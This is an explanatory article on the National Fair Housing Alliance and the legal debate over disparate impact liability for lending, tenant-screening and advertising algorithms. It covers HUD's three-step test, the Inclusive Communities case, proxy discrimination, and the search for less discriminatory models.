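# The National Fair Housing Alliance and the debate over disparate impact liability for algorithms

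## The National Fair Housing Alliance and the law of disparate impact

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) is an American civil rights organisation that works against discrimination in housing and home lending. Part of its work now concerns the statistical and machine learning models that lenders use to approve mortgages, landlords to screen tenants, insurers to set premiums and advertising platforms to choose who sees a listing. Such a model can reject one racial group far more often than another even if nobody designed it to and race is not an input. NFHA argues that US law already covers these cases through disparate impact liability, under which a neutral practice can be illegal if it harms a protected group disproportionately and without sufficient justification. (A protected group is people who share a trait the law covers, such as race, sex, disability or having children.) Industry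 groups and federal agencies have called this liability too strict, too vague or unlawful, while some legal scholars think it is too weak to matter.

### The organisation and its methods

NFHA was founded in 1988 and is based in Washington, D.C. According to NFHA's *Comments on HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* (2026), it has more than 200 member organisations and individuals. They include the local non-profits that handle most of the country's housing discrimination complaints. These groups and the Justice Department processed 20,805 complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 the year before, according to its *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026). More than 55 percent of the 2025 complaints concerned disability.

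Lisa Rice is NFHA's president and chief executive. Michael Akinwumi, a data scientist, heads its Responsible AI Lab, where researchers, engineers and lawyers study how to make automated housing decisions fairer, how to explain them, and when a human process should replace them. In *AI Innovation Explored*, her testimony to a House of Representatives committee, Rice (2024) traced this interest to the organisation's first years, when Prudential, State Farm, Nationwide and Allstate settled disputes over automated scoring, underwriting and pricing.

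Lawsuits remain one of NFHA's main tools. Facebook once let advertisers exclude African-American, Hispanic or Asian-American audiences from seeing an advertisement, but gave them no option to exclude white audiences. In a 2019 settlement with NFHA and other groups, it agreed to rebuild the system for housing, job and credit advertisements. In 2020 NFHA and local groups sued the online estate agent Redfin, which declined to serve homes below a minimum price. They alleged that this minimum excluded non-white areas more often than white ones, and Redfin agreed in a settlement to change it. Such settlements bind the company involved but set no legal precedent for others.

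NFHA also lobbies regulators in writing. In September 2026, it helped lead 27 organisations in asking the Federal Trade Commission to ban surveillance pricing, in which companies set a customer's price from what they know about that customer (Smith, 2026, *National Fair Housing Alliance and The Leadership Conference Lead Coalition of 27*). It also testifies in Congress, files briefs in other people's lawsuits and has published a framework for auditing algorithms.

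### Treatment and impact: the Black Jack case

Congress passed the Fair Housing Act (FHA) in April 1968, a week after the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) administers it. A plaintiff can sue under the Act for disparate treatment or disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, and the plaintiff has to prove discriminatory intent or motive. A disparate impact claim requires proof of a disproportionate effect that the defendant cannot adequately justify, but not proof of intent.

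A zoning dispute in Missouri shows why the difference matters. According to Carroll's case brief, *United States v. City of Black Jack, Missouri*, St. Louis County set aside 67 of 1,700 acres in an unincorporated area for multi-family housing in 1965. Four years later a religious organisation picked 11.9 acres there to rehouse poor residents of the St. Louis ghettoes. In 1970 the area became the City of Black Jack, which banned further multi-family building. The federal government sued in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, alleging in *United States v. City of Black Jack, Missouri* (1974) that the city was using its zoning powers to keep the project out.

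In *United States v. City of Black Jack, Missouri* (1974), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit struck down a city's ban on apartment buildings. The ban applied to every developer and tenant. To win on disparate treatment, the government would have had to prove that the city's leaders passed it in order to exclude Black families, and officials seldom put such motives in writing. Under disparate impact, the government could instead point to who lost the chance to live there and ask whether the city had a good enough reason for the ban. According to St. Louis Public Radio, the Eighth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to accept that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact.

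Disparate impact theory came from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered an employer that required manual labourers to hold a high school diploma and pass two intelligence tests. The workers did not contest a finding that the company had no racial purpose, but they won because the company could not show that diplomas and test scores were related to job performance. *Griggs* is arguably closer to disputes over credit scores and screening models than the zoning cases are, since the practice at issue was a score with a cutoff.

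### HUD's three-step test

For decades the courts worked out the details case by case. In 2013 HUD wrote a single test into its regulations, with a burden of proof at each step:

1. **Prima facie case.** The plaintiff must prove that a particular practice caused, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect.
2. **Business necessity.** The defendant must then prove that the practice is necessary to achieve one or more "substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interests". HUD avoided the phrase "business necessity" because the Act also binds public bodies and non-profits, but the idea is the same as in employment law.
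3. **Less discriminatory alternative (LDA).** If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that another practice would serve the same interests with a smaller disparity.

Suppose a landlord rejects every applicant who scores below 650 on a tenant-screening model. A rejected applicant would first have to prove that the cutoff causes a disproportionate share of, say, Black applicants to be rejected. If the applicant proves this, the landlord would have to show that it needs the cutoff to find tenants who pay their rent. If the landlord shows this, the applicant could still answer that a cutoff of 620, or a different model, would find such tenants just as well and exclude fewer Black applicants.

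Lawyers and statisticians often measure the disparity with the adverse impact ratio, which is the protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's rate. If a lender approves 45 percent of Black applicants and 60 percent of white applicants, the ratio is 45/60, or 0.75. Federal employment guidelines from 1978 set four-fifths as a rule of thumb for when a gap deserves attention, but HUD's test has no numerical threshold. Because the ratio does not show what caused the gap, even a very low ratio is only evidence toward a prima facie case and does not establish liability by itself.

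### *Inclusive Communities*

Two years after HUD issued its rule, the Supreme Court decided whether the FHA allows disparate impact claims in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015). The case began with a dispute over where to put low-income housing in Dallas.

The federal government subsidises low-income housing through tax credits, which state agencies give to developers. A landlord who benefits from the credits may not refuse tenants just because they pay with a federal housing voucher, so where voucher families can live depends largely on where these buildings are. The Inclusive Communities Project (ICP), a non-profit that helps mostly Black voucher families move to mostly white suburbs, sued the Texas housing department in 2008. It argued that the department approved too many credits in Black inner-city areas and too few in white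 suburban ones. Between 1999 and 2008, the department had approved credits for 49.7 percent of the proposed non-elderly units in the areas with the fewest white residents, compared with 37.4 percent in the areas with the most. In the city of Dallas, 92 percent of the subsidised units were in census tracts where white residents were a minority.

The trial judge ruled for ICP because the department had failed to prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed. While the department appealed, HUD issued its 2013 rule, which requires the plaintiff to prove that such an alternative exists, and the appeals court reversed the judgment for that reason. The Supreme Court then considered the more basic question of whether disparate impact claims are valid under the FHA, and on 25 June 2015 it held, by five votes to four, that they are.

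Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion starts from the text of Section 804(a), which makes it unlawful to refuse to sell or rent, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny", a dwelling because of race or another protected trait. Kennedy read "otherwise make unavailable" as referring to results, and likened it to "otherwise adversely affect" in the employment statute at issue in *Griggs*. Texas objected that nobody acts "because of race" unless race is a reason for the action. Kennedy answered that the Court had allowed disparate impact claims under the employment statutes, which contain the same words. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, argued that *Griggs* itself was wrong because it had followed an agency's preferences instead of what Congress enacted.

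The argument from history is harder to dismiss, and Kennedy gave it great weight. By 1988, all nine federal appeals courts to consider the question had held that the FHA allows disparate impact claims. Congress knew of those rulings when it amended the Act that year, but kept the key wording. It also added three exemptions, one of which lets landlords turn away people convicted of making or dealing drugs. A landlord who rejects applicants over a drug conviction is not treating them differently because of race, so the exemption would be pointless if the Act covered only disparate treatment. Another exemption, for property appraisers, is in section 805, which covers mortgages and other property transactions and lacks the phrase "otherwise make unavailable". Kennedy took its placement as a sign that Congress understood disparate impact to apply to that section too, which matters a good deal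 for lending models.

Kennedy then hedged the holding with limits:

- A statistical disparity is not enough. The plaintiff must identify the defendant's policy and show that it caused the disparity, under what the Court called a "robust causality requirement". A one-off decision, such as where to put a single building, may not count as a policy.
- Defendants must have room to explain the valid interest behind a policy. The law targets "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers" and does not let judges choose between two reasonable plans.
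- Courts should avoid any reading that pushes defendants into racial quotas to escape lawsuits, and should prefer race-neutral remedies. Numerical racial targets could themselves be unconstitutional.

When the case returned to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas in Dallas, the same trial judge, Sidney Fitzwater, dismissed the claim because of these limits. He had earlier described ICP's initial burden as not a heavy one. His August 2016 decision in *Inclusive Communities Project, Inc. v. Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs* considered evidence on the more competitive of two types of credit, for which 21 percent of applications for units in white areas were approved, compared with 41 percent in minority areas. Dividing the first rate by the second, as if they were rates for people, gives about 0.51, far below four-fifths.

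Fitzwater held that ICP had not identified a specific policy, because it had attacked the department's "discretion" in general, over many years in which the rules kept changing. ICP had not proved causation either, because it never showed what the pattern would have been if the department had simply followed its points system. In 1999, strict adherence to points would have put more units in a minority area. Federal preferences for poor neighbourhoods, local zoning and developers' own choices might all have contributed to the pattern, and ICP did not rebut the department's statement that no developer had sought credits in a predominantly white part of the city since 1995. The department therefore never had to justify its practices. Lake and Richardson's case history, *Inclusive Communities Project v. Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs* (begun in 2015), records that the judge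 refused a new trial in October. Texas Housers' *Fair housing case produces lasting changes for Texas and nation* (2016) disputed the view that he had declared the segregation of Dallas's subsidised housing legal. That is fair, because failing to prove a claim about one agency's discretion does not settle claims about other policies. But the ruling also shows that a plaintiff needs much more than a large disparity.

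### Statute, rule and ruling

The present dispute depends on who has the authority to say what the law is. Only Congress can amend a statute such as the FHA. An agency rule, such as HUD's three-step test, is the agency's interpretation of a statute, and a later administration can rewrite or repeal it. HUD replaced its 2013 rule in 2020, but a federal court in Massachusetts blocked the replacement before it took effect, and HUD reinstated the 2013 version in 2023. Courts have the final say on what a statute means. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies on ambiguous statutes, so judges need not accept an agency's reading.

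In January, HUD (2026) relied on *Loper Bright* when it proposed to delete the test and leave the matter to the courts. The proposal was still pending when HUD (2026) issued a supplementary notice in August. Deleting the rule would not undo *Inclusive Communities*, because the Court's holding rests on the statute. *Loper Bright* also weakens HUD's position, because the agency's opposition to disparate impact has no more binding force than its support.

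NFHA objects that the repeal would leave HUD's investigators and administrative judges without the standard they use to handle complaints, and that HUD's real aim is to stop handling them. The repeal could also make the law less uniform for private plaintiffs. NFHA describes the three steps as a framework that courts have applied for decades, but the appeals court in the Texas case observed in 2014 that circuits had used several different standards. That court adopted HUD's steps in the same opinion, so they would still apply in that circuit after a repeal. Judges in other circuits might divide the burden of proof differently.

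Disparate impact claims have weaker legal support under credit law than under the FHA. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 bars discrimination in all lending, including mortgages, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact, and the 1988 amendments that helped persuade it in 2015 concern only the FHA. No Supreme Court ruling therefore prevented the CFPB from rewriting Regulation B in 2026 to say that ECOA does not authorise such claims, a change reported in American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*.

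### Too strict or too weak

Lenders, landlords and insurers have long argued that the test is too demanding. Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Remove Its Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Rule* (2026) reports that the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies and a second insurance trade group sued soon after HUD adopted the 2013 rule. In 2015, trade groups for banks, consumer lenders, credit bureaus and Texas landlords urged the Supreme Court to reject disparate impact claims, while NFHA filed a brief on the other side. HUD's 2026 proposal quotes an executive order in which President Trump claims that any difference in outcomes creates a "near insurmountable presumption of discrimination" under the test.

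NFHA replies that the test contains no such presumption, since the plaintiff carries the burden at the start and again at the end. The Dallas dismissal supports this. The industry's more specific complaint is that a lender may struggle to know in advance which version of a model is legally safe. A model that predicts default accurately will usually produce some disparity, because income, debt and credit history differ between groups, and developers can always build another version.

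Several scholars make the opposite criticism. Morris-Sammons (2025), in *Pleading for Housing Justice*, argues that the robust causality requirement has led courts to ignore the history of segregation and has made claims very hard to establish. His argument concerns housing policy in general rather than algorithms. Critics who write about machine learning add that a lender can justify a model by its predictive accuracy, even when the model was trained on data that reflect past discrimination. They also doubt that an outsider can show which part of a confidential model caused a disparity, since ICP could not do so even with a published points system.

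## Proxy discrimination and proving that a model caused a disparity

Lenders and landlords seldom give a model an applicant's race, so disputes about models usually concern proxies, which are inputs or combinations of inputs that carry information about a protected trait. In a February 2026 letter to HUD, the National Fair Housing Alliance argued that automated housing decisions often depend on such inputs, and that disparate impact is often the only workable remedy because a plaintiff can hardly prove intent when a trade-secret model made the decision. Both claims depend on what counts as a proxy and what a court will accept as proof that the model caused the harm.

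### Three meanings of proxy discrimination

A *deliberate proxy* is a neutral variable that someone chooses in order to exclude a group. If a lender refuses loans in certain ZIP codes because Black families live there, the ZIP code is a proxy for race, and the law treats the refusal as disparate treatment. The label can be applied too broadly. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA Denounces HUD's Latest Attack on Fair Housing Discrimination Enforcement Tool*, Lisa Rice complained that Attorney General Pam Bondi had called programmes for "first-generation" beneficiaries discriminatory because the term might stand in for race. Rice found this hard to reconcile with the administration's hostility to disparate impact.

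A *predictive stand-in* is a variable that predicts well only because it tracks the protected trait, and a model can rely on one without anyone having a bad motive. NFHA's example is a recruitment model that Amazon trained on ten years of résumés. Men had held most of the technical jobs, so the model marked down résumés that suggested the applicant was a woman. One way to spot a stand-in is to compare people within a single group. If higher earners default less often among Black borrowers and also among white borrowers, income helps predict default apart from race, even though average incomes differ between the two groups. A variable that predicts default across all borrowers but not within either group gets all its predictive value from race.

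A *combined proxy* is harder to see, because each ingredient looks harmless. Imagine two groups of 100 applicants and a model with two yes/no inputs:

| Answers to the two inputs | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes and yes | 50 | 0 |
| No and no | 50 | 0 |
| Yes and no | 0 | 50 |
| No and yes | 0 | 50 |

Half of each group answers yes to the first input, and half of each group answers yes to the second, so neither input alone correlates with group membership or helps predict it. Together, the two answers identify the group of all 200 people, because they match for everyone in group A and differ for everyone in group B. If a landlord accepts only applicants who answer yes to both, half of group A gets in and nobody from group B does. This one-line rule, which uses no machine learning, produces an adverse impact ratio of zero.

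In *Reconsideration of HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* (2019), the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and a group of academics pointed out that surname and ZIP code are each weak evidence of a person's race but much stronger evidence together. They also cited work by Samuel Yeom, Anupam Datta and Matt Fredrikson (2018) on a predictive policing model in which no single variable was a particularly strong proxy for race, but a combination of many variables was.

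A disparate impact claim does not require a proxy. In 2007 the Federal Reserve reported to Congress that the credit characteristics in scoring models do not serve as substitutes for race, ethnicity or sex, and that scores differ substantially between demographic groups. Under HUD's three-step test, a plaintiff could start from the difference in scores and ignore the finding about substitutes. Proxies matter to that plaintiff mainly because defendants want the absence of proxies to count as a defence.

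### Whether training a model produces proxies

The best-known argument that models will find proxies for protected traits comes from Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*. They use "proxy" for any variable, or combination of variables, that helps a model predict by standing in for a protected trait. If such a trait helps to predict something a company cares about, but the law forbids the company to use it, a model trained for accuracy will give weight to other data that recover the lost information. If the obvious proxies are removed, the model will rely on less obvious ones. In one of their examples, an insurer may not ask about a gene linked to cancer, but its model can use an applicant's membership of an online group for carriers.

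Their claim that this is inevitable holds only where no permissible data capture the trait's predictive power more directly. If race predicts default only because of differences in income and savings, a model with good data on both gains little accuracy from reconstructing race. Such data may not exist for genes, but there is a good deal of it for mortgages, and how complete it is remains an empirical question.

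In *The Input Fallacy* (2022), Talia Gillis studied mortgage lending using a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston dataset of roughly 3,000 applications from 1990, which records race and dozens of financial details. The dataset does not show who later defaulted, so she simulated defaults, trained models to predict them and compared the predicted risk of different groups. Leaving out race did little to narrow the gap in predicted risk between white and minority applicants. Using the same data in *Big Data and Discrimination* (2019), Gillis and Jann Spiess had found that a gap remained even after they also removed the ten variables most correlated with race. In the 2022 paper, Gillis concluded that regulators should examine a model's outcomes instead of vetting its inputs. She also showed that giving a model the protected trait can sometimes reduce the disparity.

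The experiment shows that excluding inputs can fail, but because the defaults are simulated and the applications are decades old, it doesn't show how large the gap is at any lender today. A persistent gap also doesn't prove that the model has inferred race, because groups that differ in debt and income would get different predictions even from a model that had inferred nothing about race.

Switching from traditional statistical models to machine learning could affect racial groups differently because the new model triangulates race from other inputs, or because it fits more flexible relationships between ordinary financial variables and default. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Andreas Fuster and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these explanations by predicting default on a large set of real US mortgages with both kinds of model. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely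 to gain from the switch, and attributed the increased disparity in interest rates primarily to flexibility. This counts against the idea that credit models work chiefly by reconstructing race. A model still cannot be certified by its list of inputs, because a disparity that comes from flexible relationships will not show up there either.

### HUD's 2019 proposal

In August 2019, HUD proposed to make inputs a defence. Under the HUD proposal, a defendant could defeat a claim about a model in any of three ways:

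1. **Inputs.** Disclose the material factors in the model, show that none of them relies in any material part on "substitutes or close proxies" for a protected trait, and show that the model predicts credit risk or some similar valid objective.
2. **Third-party model.** Show that a recognised third party, which sets industry standards, produced or maintains the model, and that the defendant uses it as intended.
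3. **Outside review.** Show that a neutral expert has validated the model and found no close proxies among its inputs.

HUD tied all three defences to the "robust causality" that the Supreme Court had required in *Inclusive Communities*. It reasoned that a defendant could break down a model "piece-by-piece" and show that no factor in it could have caused the disparity. Its reasons for the third-party defence were more practical. A landlord who buys a standard screening score may have no access to the factors behind it and so be unable to defend them. Winning a suit against that landlord would also stop only one company from using the model, while winning against the designer would remove it from the whole industry. HUD denied that it was creating a special exemption, and noted that models can extend credit to people whom lenders had underserved.

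Companies in property, credit and insurance had asked for exemptions covering underwriting and risk-based pricing. According to MBA Newslink's *HUD Proposes Revised 'Disparate Impact' Rule*, HUD's proposal largely followed the recommendations of the Mortgage Bankers Association and other trade groups. But some companies in the industry opposed it. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Businesses, Policymakers, Advocates, Experts Submit Thousands of Comments Opposing HUD's Attack* (2019) reports more than 45,000 comments and lists Lending Club, an online lender, and ZestFinance, which builds machine learning models for lenders, among the opponents.

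In *HUD's Proposed Rule Is a Direct Assault on the Supreme Court's Decision*, NFHA's general counsel, Morgan Williams (2019), focused his objections on timing. HUD wanted plaintiffs to allege at the outset, with supporting facts, that a practice was "arbitrary, artificial, and unnecessary". Williams argued that almost every policy has some plausible justification, which a plaintiff can usually test only after discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. In the Black Jack case, for instance, the city cited traffic, crowded schools and property values, and it took a full factual record to show that these reasons had no basis. Williams also recalled that in 2017 HUD had defended its existing rule against an insurance trade group by telling a court that nothing in *Inclusive Communities* cast doubt on the rule. He discussed models only briefly, writing that HUD was offering "special exemptions"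 that would shelter discrimination by algorithm.

The computer scientists and digital rights groups made a more technical objection in *Reconsideration of HUD's Implementation*, calling the inputs defence "scientifically incoherent" because it assumes that a model built from harmless parts must be harmless. The two-input example supports their objection. HUD suggested that a plaintiff could answer the defence by showing that some factor correlates with a protected group, but in the example neither factor does, and the model still excludes everyone in group B.

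They gave further reasons why a list of inputs is not enough. The same input can predict well for one group and badly for another, as when some students take an admissions test several times with a private tutor and others take it once without one. People can also introduce a disparity when they use the scores. A letting agency might overlook a poor score when an existing tenant has recommended the applicant, which can skew its decisions even if the scores are sound. The choice of what to predict can also cause a disparity. NFHA's 2026 letter cites a health-care algorithm that used spending as a measure of need. Black patients incurred about $1,800 less in medical costs a year than equally ill white patients, so the algorithm rated them as less sick, a fault that checking the inputs for close proxies would not have revealed.

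The word "close" was also a problem because HUD did not define it. Rieke, Koepke and Janardan (2019), in *Comments to the Department of Housing and Urban Development on Disparate Impact*, written for the non-profit Upturn, predicted that judges would have to rule on statistical disputes on which experts disagree. The AI Now Institute and a New York University law centre went further and argued that nobody can rank the proxies in an algorithm by closeness. This seems too strong, because statisticians can measure how well an input, or a set of inputs, predicts race. But they cannot determine when the prediction becomes good enough to be unlawful, and HUD did not specify this either.

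HUD had identified a real difficulty with third-party models, but immunity for the lenders who use them was a poor remedy. Rieke and colleagues warned of an "accountability black hole", because the FHA does not clearly cover every vendor. They noted that vendors such as the credit-scoring company FICO already indemnify lenders who use their products, so a lender can pass on the cost of a bad model and still be held responsible for it. Immunity would also give lenders less reason to test the models they buy. The proposal led to the 2020 rule that the federal court in Massachusetts blocked.

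### The $765 million claim

In its 2026 letter, NFHA also states that researchers found that "algorithmic systems" overcharge Black and Latino mortgage borrowers by $765 million a year. It cites a November 2019 draft of *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* by Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse, Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace.

The four economists wanted to isolate price differences that credit risk cannot explain. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy most ordinary US mortgages, take on the risk of default and charge for it according to a published grid of credit scores and loan-to-value ratios. Two borrowers in the same cell therefore cost the lender the same in credit risk, so if one pays a higher interest rate, the lender must have a reason other than credit risk.

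In the draft, Black and Latino borrowers paid 7.9 basis points more on loans to buy a home and 3.6 more on refinancing. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so 7.9 basis points cost about $237 a year on a $300,000 loan. The $765 million is the yearly total across all lenders, including those that deal with borrowers face to face, so it is not an estimate for algorithmic systems. The draft's findings were fairly favorable to algorithmic lenders, whose rate gap was more than a third smaller and who showed no discrimination in rejecting applicants. An earlier version, which the Center for Democracy & Technology and its co-signatories quoted in 2019, put the algorithmic lenders' gap at 5.3 basis points for purchases and 2.0 for refinancing.

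The version published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2022 reduced the total to just over $450 million a year and dropped most of the favorable findings about algorithms. Online lenders' disparities were similar to other lenders' on mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but lower on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration.

NFHA therefore cited a superseded figure and attached it to the wrong lenders. A corrected sentence would still help its case, since the published paper found that algorithmic pricing had not removed the gap on the main type of mortgage. But a gap in interest rates alone is weaker evidence of overcharging than NFHA's letter implies. In *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo (2021) studied government-insured loans with data on both upfront charges and interest rates. They too found that minority borrowers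 paid higher rates, but those borrowers had also bought fewer discount points, which are upfront fees paid in return for a lower rate. Once they accounted for the points, the gap disappeared. Most of the loans behind the $765 million were of a different type, so both results can be right.

### Causation in court

A plaintiff must prove that a particular defendant's practice caused a particular disparity, so a national estimate is not enough. A model should make that proof easier in one respect. The Dallas plaintiffs lost partly because they challenged years of discretionary decisions by officials and could not say what would have happened without that discretion. A model is a fixed procedure, so an expert who has a copy can change or remove one input, run the same applicants through again and count how many decisions change.

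Plaintiffs have difficulty getting a copy of the model and then knowing how finely they must dissect it. HUD wrote in 2019 that a plaintiff who challenges a whole programme must explain how the programme itself, rather than a particular element, causes the disparity. Congress addressed this problem in employment law in 1991 by letting plaintiffs challenge an entire decision-making process if they can show that its elements cannot be separated. The FHA has no equivalent clause, although many machine learning models have elements that cannot be separated.

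In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, Mary Louis and other renters with federal housing vouchers sued the company behind a tenant-screening score that landlords use to accept or reject applicants. They alleged that the score penalised Black and Hispanic applicants because it relied on credit history and debts unrelated to rent, while ignoring the voucher, which guarantees the landlord a large part of the rent each month. The defence HUD proposed in 2019 would not have involved examining the voucher's omission from the score.

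SafeRent answered that landlords make the rental decisions. In July 2023 the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts let the FHA race claim proceed against the company. At that stage the plaintiffs needed only plausible allegations, so the ruling did not establish that the score had caused a disparity. SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing, and the court approved the settlement in November 2024. Under its terms, SafeRent may not show landlords a score for applicants who use vouchers for five years, unless an independent organisation has validated the score for those applicants.

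*Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* went to trial. Carmen Arroyo wanted to move her son Mikhail, whom an accident had left severely disabled, from a nursing home into her flat. CoreLogic's screening product, CrimSAFE, reported to the landlord that Mikhail had a disqualifying criminal record, but didn't show the property's staff the details. The record was a shoplifting charge from before the accident, which the authorities had since dropped. In 2019 the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut refused to dismiss the case and accepted that a screening company could be liable under the FHA.

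After hearing the evidence, the same court ruled for CoreLogic on the housing claims in July 2023. The landlord had chosen which kinds of records CrimSAFE flagged and had the final say over who moved in, so the court found that CoreLogic had not made the flat unavailable. The plaintiffs appealed.

The Connecticut ruling leaves a gap in liability similar to the one Upturn had warned about. HUD's proposal would have let a landlord avoid liability because someone else built the model, while the ruling cleared the builder because the landlord made the decision. If courts adopted both positions, an applicant might have nobody to sue. Under the current rule, the landlord at least remains a possible defendant, and the SafeRent decision suggests that some judges will keep the vendor in the case too. Neither decision binds courts elsewhere.

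### What NFHA's settlements left open

NFHA's 2019 settlement with Facebook avoided the problem of causation because it dealt mainly with targeting, which is the advertiser's choice of audience. Selecting people by age, sex or ZIP code excludes others, and no statistics are needed to show this. The rebuilt system removed those options and required any geographical target to cover a radius of at least 15 miles.

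Once an advertiser has chosen an audience, Facebook's own model handles delivery, deciding which members of that audience see the advertisement. Muhammad Ali and colleagues, among them Aaron Rieke of Upturn, tested delivery by buying advertisements. They reported in *Discrimination Through Optimization* (2019) that it could be skewed by race and sex even when the advertiser had not targeted anyone. Facebook does not collect its users' race, so any racial skew must come from proxies of the predictive or combined kind. HUD charged Facebook over delivery nine days after the company announced its settlement with NFHA. Rieke and colleagues wrote that they could hardly see how HUD would make a prima facie case against Facebook under the rule HUD proposed that summer. The Justice Department eventually took up the complaint, which also ended in a settlement, and in 2022 Facebook's parent company,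 Meta, agreed to change the delivery system as well.

In 2026 NFHA settled with Tenant Turner, whose software pre-screens renters and books viewings for landlords. Like the Facebook settlement, the agreement can change the company's practices without a judge deciding whether the software caused a disparity, how much of the model a plaintiff must explain, or whether a business that supplies software rather than housing is liable under the FHA for the result.

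## Business necessity and the search for a less discriminatory model

At the second step of HUD's test, the obvious defence of a model is that it predicts who will default or miss the rent. If courts accept that defence for any accurate model, most claims will depend on whether someone can identify a fairer model that predicts about as well.

### Whether accurate prediction is enough

Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, made the best-known argument that disparate impact law lets most models through. They wrote about employment, but their reasoning carries over to credit and housing:

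1. A practice passes the second step if it serves a legitimate aim, and predicting an outcome that matters to the business is a legitimate aim.
2. Machine learning finds the patterns in past records that best predict a chosen outcome, so a competently built model will predict it, at least in similar records.
3. Those records can carry the prejudices of earlier decision-makers or the inequalities of society at large.
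4. Developers test the model on more records of the same kind, so a bias that runs through all of them doesn't show up as error.
5. A model can therefore count as necessary even though it learned from biased records.

NFHA accepts the third premise. Rice told Congress that decades of redlining and segregation survive in the data lenders feed their models. If Barocas and Selbst are right, the law she relies on would excuse many of the models she worries about. Credit law offers their argument some support. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, say it is widely accepted that an empirical prediction of creditworthiness is likely to count as a business necessity. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) notes the lack of successful disparate impact challenges to credit scores.

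The fourth premise is stronger for hiring than for lending, because a manager's rating of an employee may be pure prejudice, while a missed mortgage payment is a fact. But a lender sees repayment only from the people it approved, so it has no repayment records for the good borrowers it turned away.

Plaintiffs can attack the first premise by challenging what the model predicts. For example, a tenant-screening model might predict whether a landlord will file for eviction, which depends on the landlord's habits as well as the tenant's payments. Changing the target can reduce disparate impact without new data. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) cites work on American tax audits in which researchers did this by predicting how much money an audit would recover instead of whether there was fraud. The paper would require a company to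 justify its definition of good performance as part of proving necessity.

A second reply is to require more than correlation. *Incomprehensible Discrimination*, by James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich, is written as a ruling by a fictional court, which holds that an employer must explain why its model's scores correlate with job performance. Models that work for reasons nobody understands would fail this test, but a lender could easily explain why debt predicts default.

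### HUD's prediction defence

In September 2020 HUD tried to make accurate prediction a formal defence. Its final rule replaced the three defences for models that it had proposed in 2019. A defendant could show that a practice was meant to predict an outcome, that the prediction served a valid interest, and that the predicted outcome did not have a disparate impact on the protected group compared with similarly situated people outside it. A plaintiff could still win by proving that a less discriminatory practice would achieve the same outcome without materially greater costs or burdens.

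HUD illustrated the defence with default rates. It reasoned that if a lender's standard were needlessly strict for a protected group, the group's approved borrowers should default less often than other borrowers. If they defaulted just as often, the standard was not too strict. But an average over all approved borrowers is weak evidence of how a model treats people near the cutoff. A group with many very safe borrowers will have a low average default rate wherever the cutoff is. Default rates also cannot show how many rejected applicants would have repaid.

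On 25 October 2020, a federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the rule with a preliminary injunction in a case brought by the Massachusetts Fair Housing Center and another organisation. He found that HUD had probably failed to justify changes that risked "effectively neutering" disparate impact liability, some of which had no basis in any judicial decision. NFHA had sued separately in California three days earlier, and a third group of plaintiffs had sued in Connecticut. The courts paused all three cases while HUD reconsidered the rule. In August 2021, NFHA led a coalition letter in favour of restoring the 2013 version. The Massachusetts judge had ruled on HUD's reasons for changing the rule, and did not decide whether the statute itself allows accurate prediction as a sufficient defence.

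### Two models with nearly the same accuracy

Black and colleagues challenge the prediction defence on different grounds, arguing that a model is hardly "necessary" if an equally good one would do less harm. They base this on model multiplicity, the fact that many models can be about equally accurate while treating individuals and groups differently. Two credit models might each misjudge 200 of the same 1,000 applicants, but one might wrongly reject mostly women while the other spreads its wrongful rejections evenly between women and men. Developers who look only at accuracy have no reason to prefer the second.

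Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and can choose between two models:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A | 600 | 590 |
| Approved in group B | 420 | 490 |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Total loans | 1,020 | 1,080 |
| Default rate | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| Expected defaults | about 41 | about 44 |

Model 2 makes 60 more loans than Model 1, with three or four more defaults. A lender that insists on equal accuracy could object to its higher default rate. Gillis and colleagues use a rule of thumb that a lender needs three good accounts to make up for one default, and on that assumption Model 2 earns about 5 percent more than Model 1. Model 1 earns more only if a default wipes out the profit on more than about 16 good loans, which is possible where margins are thin and losses are large. The difference in default rates also may not be real,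 since a 4 percent rate measured on about 1,000 loans has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points.

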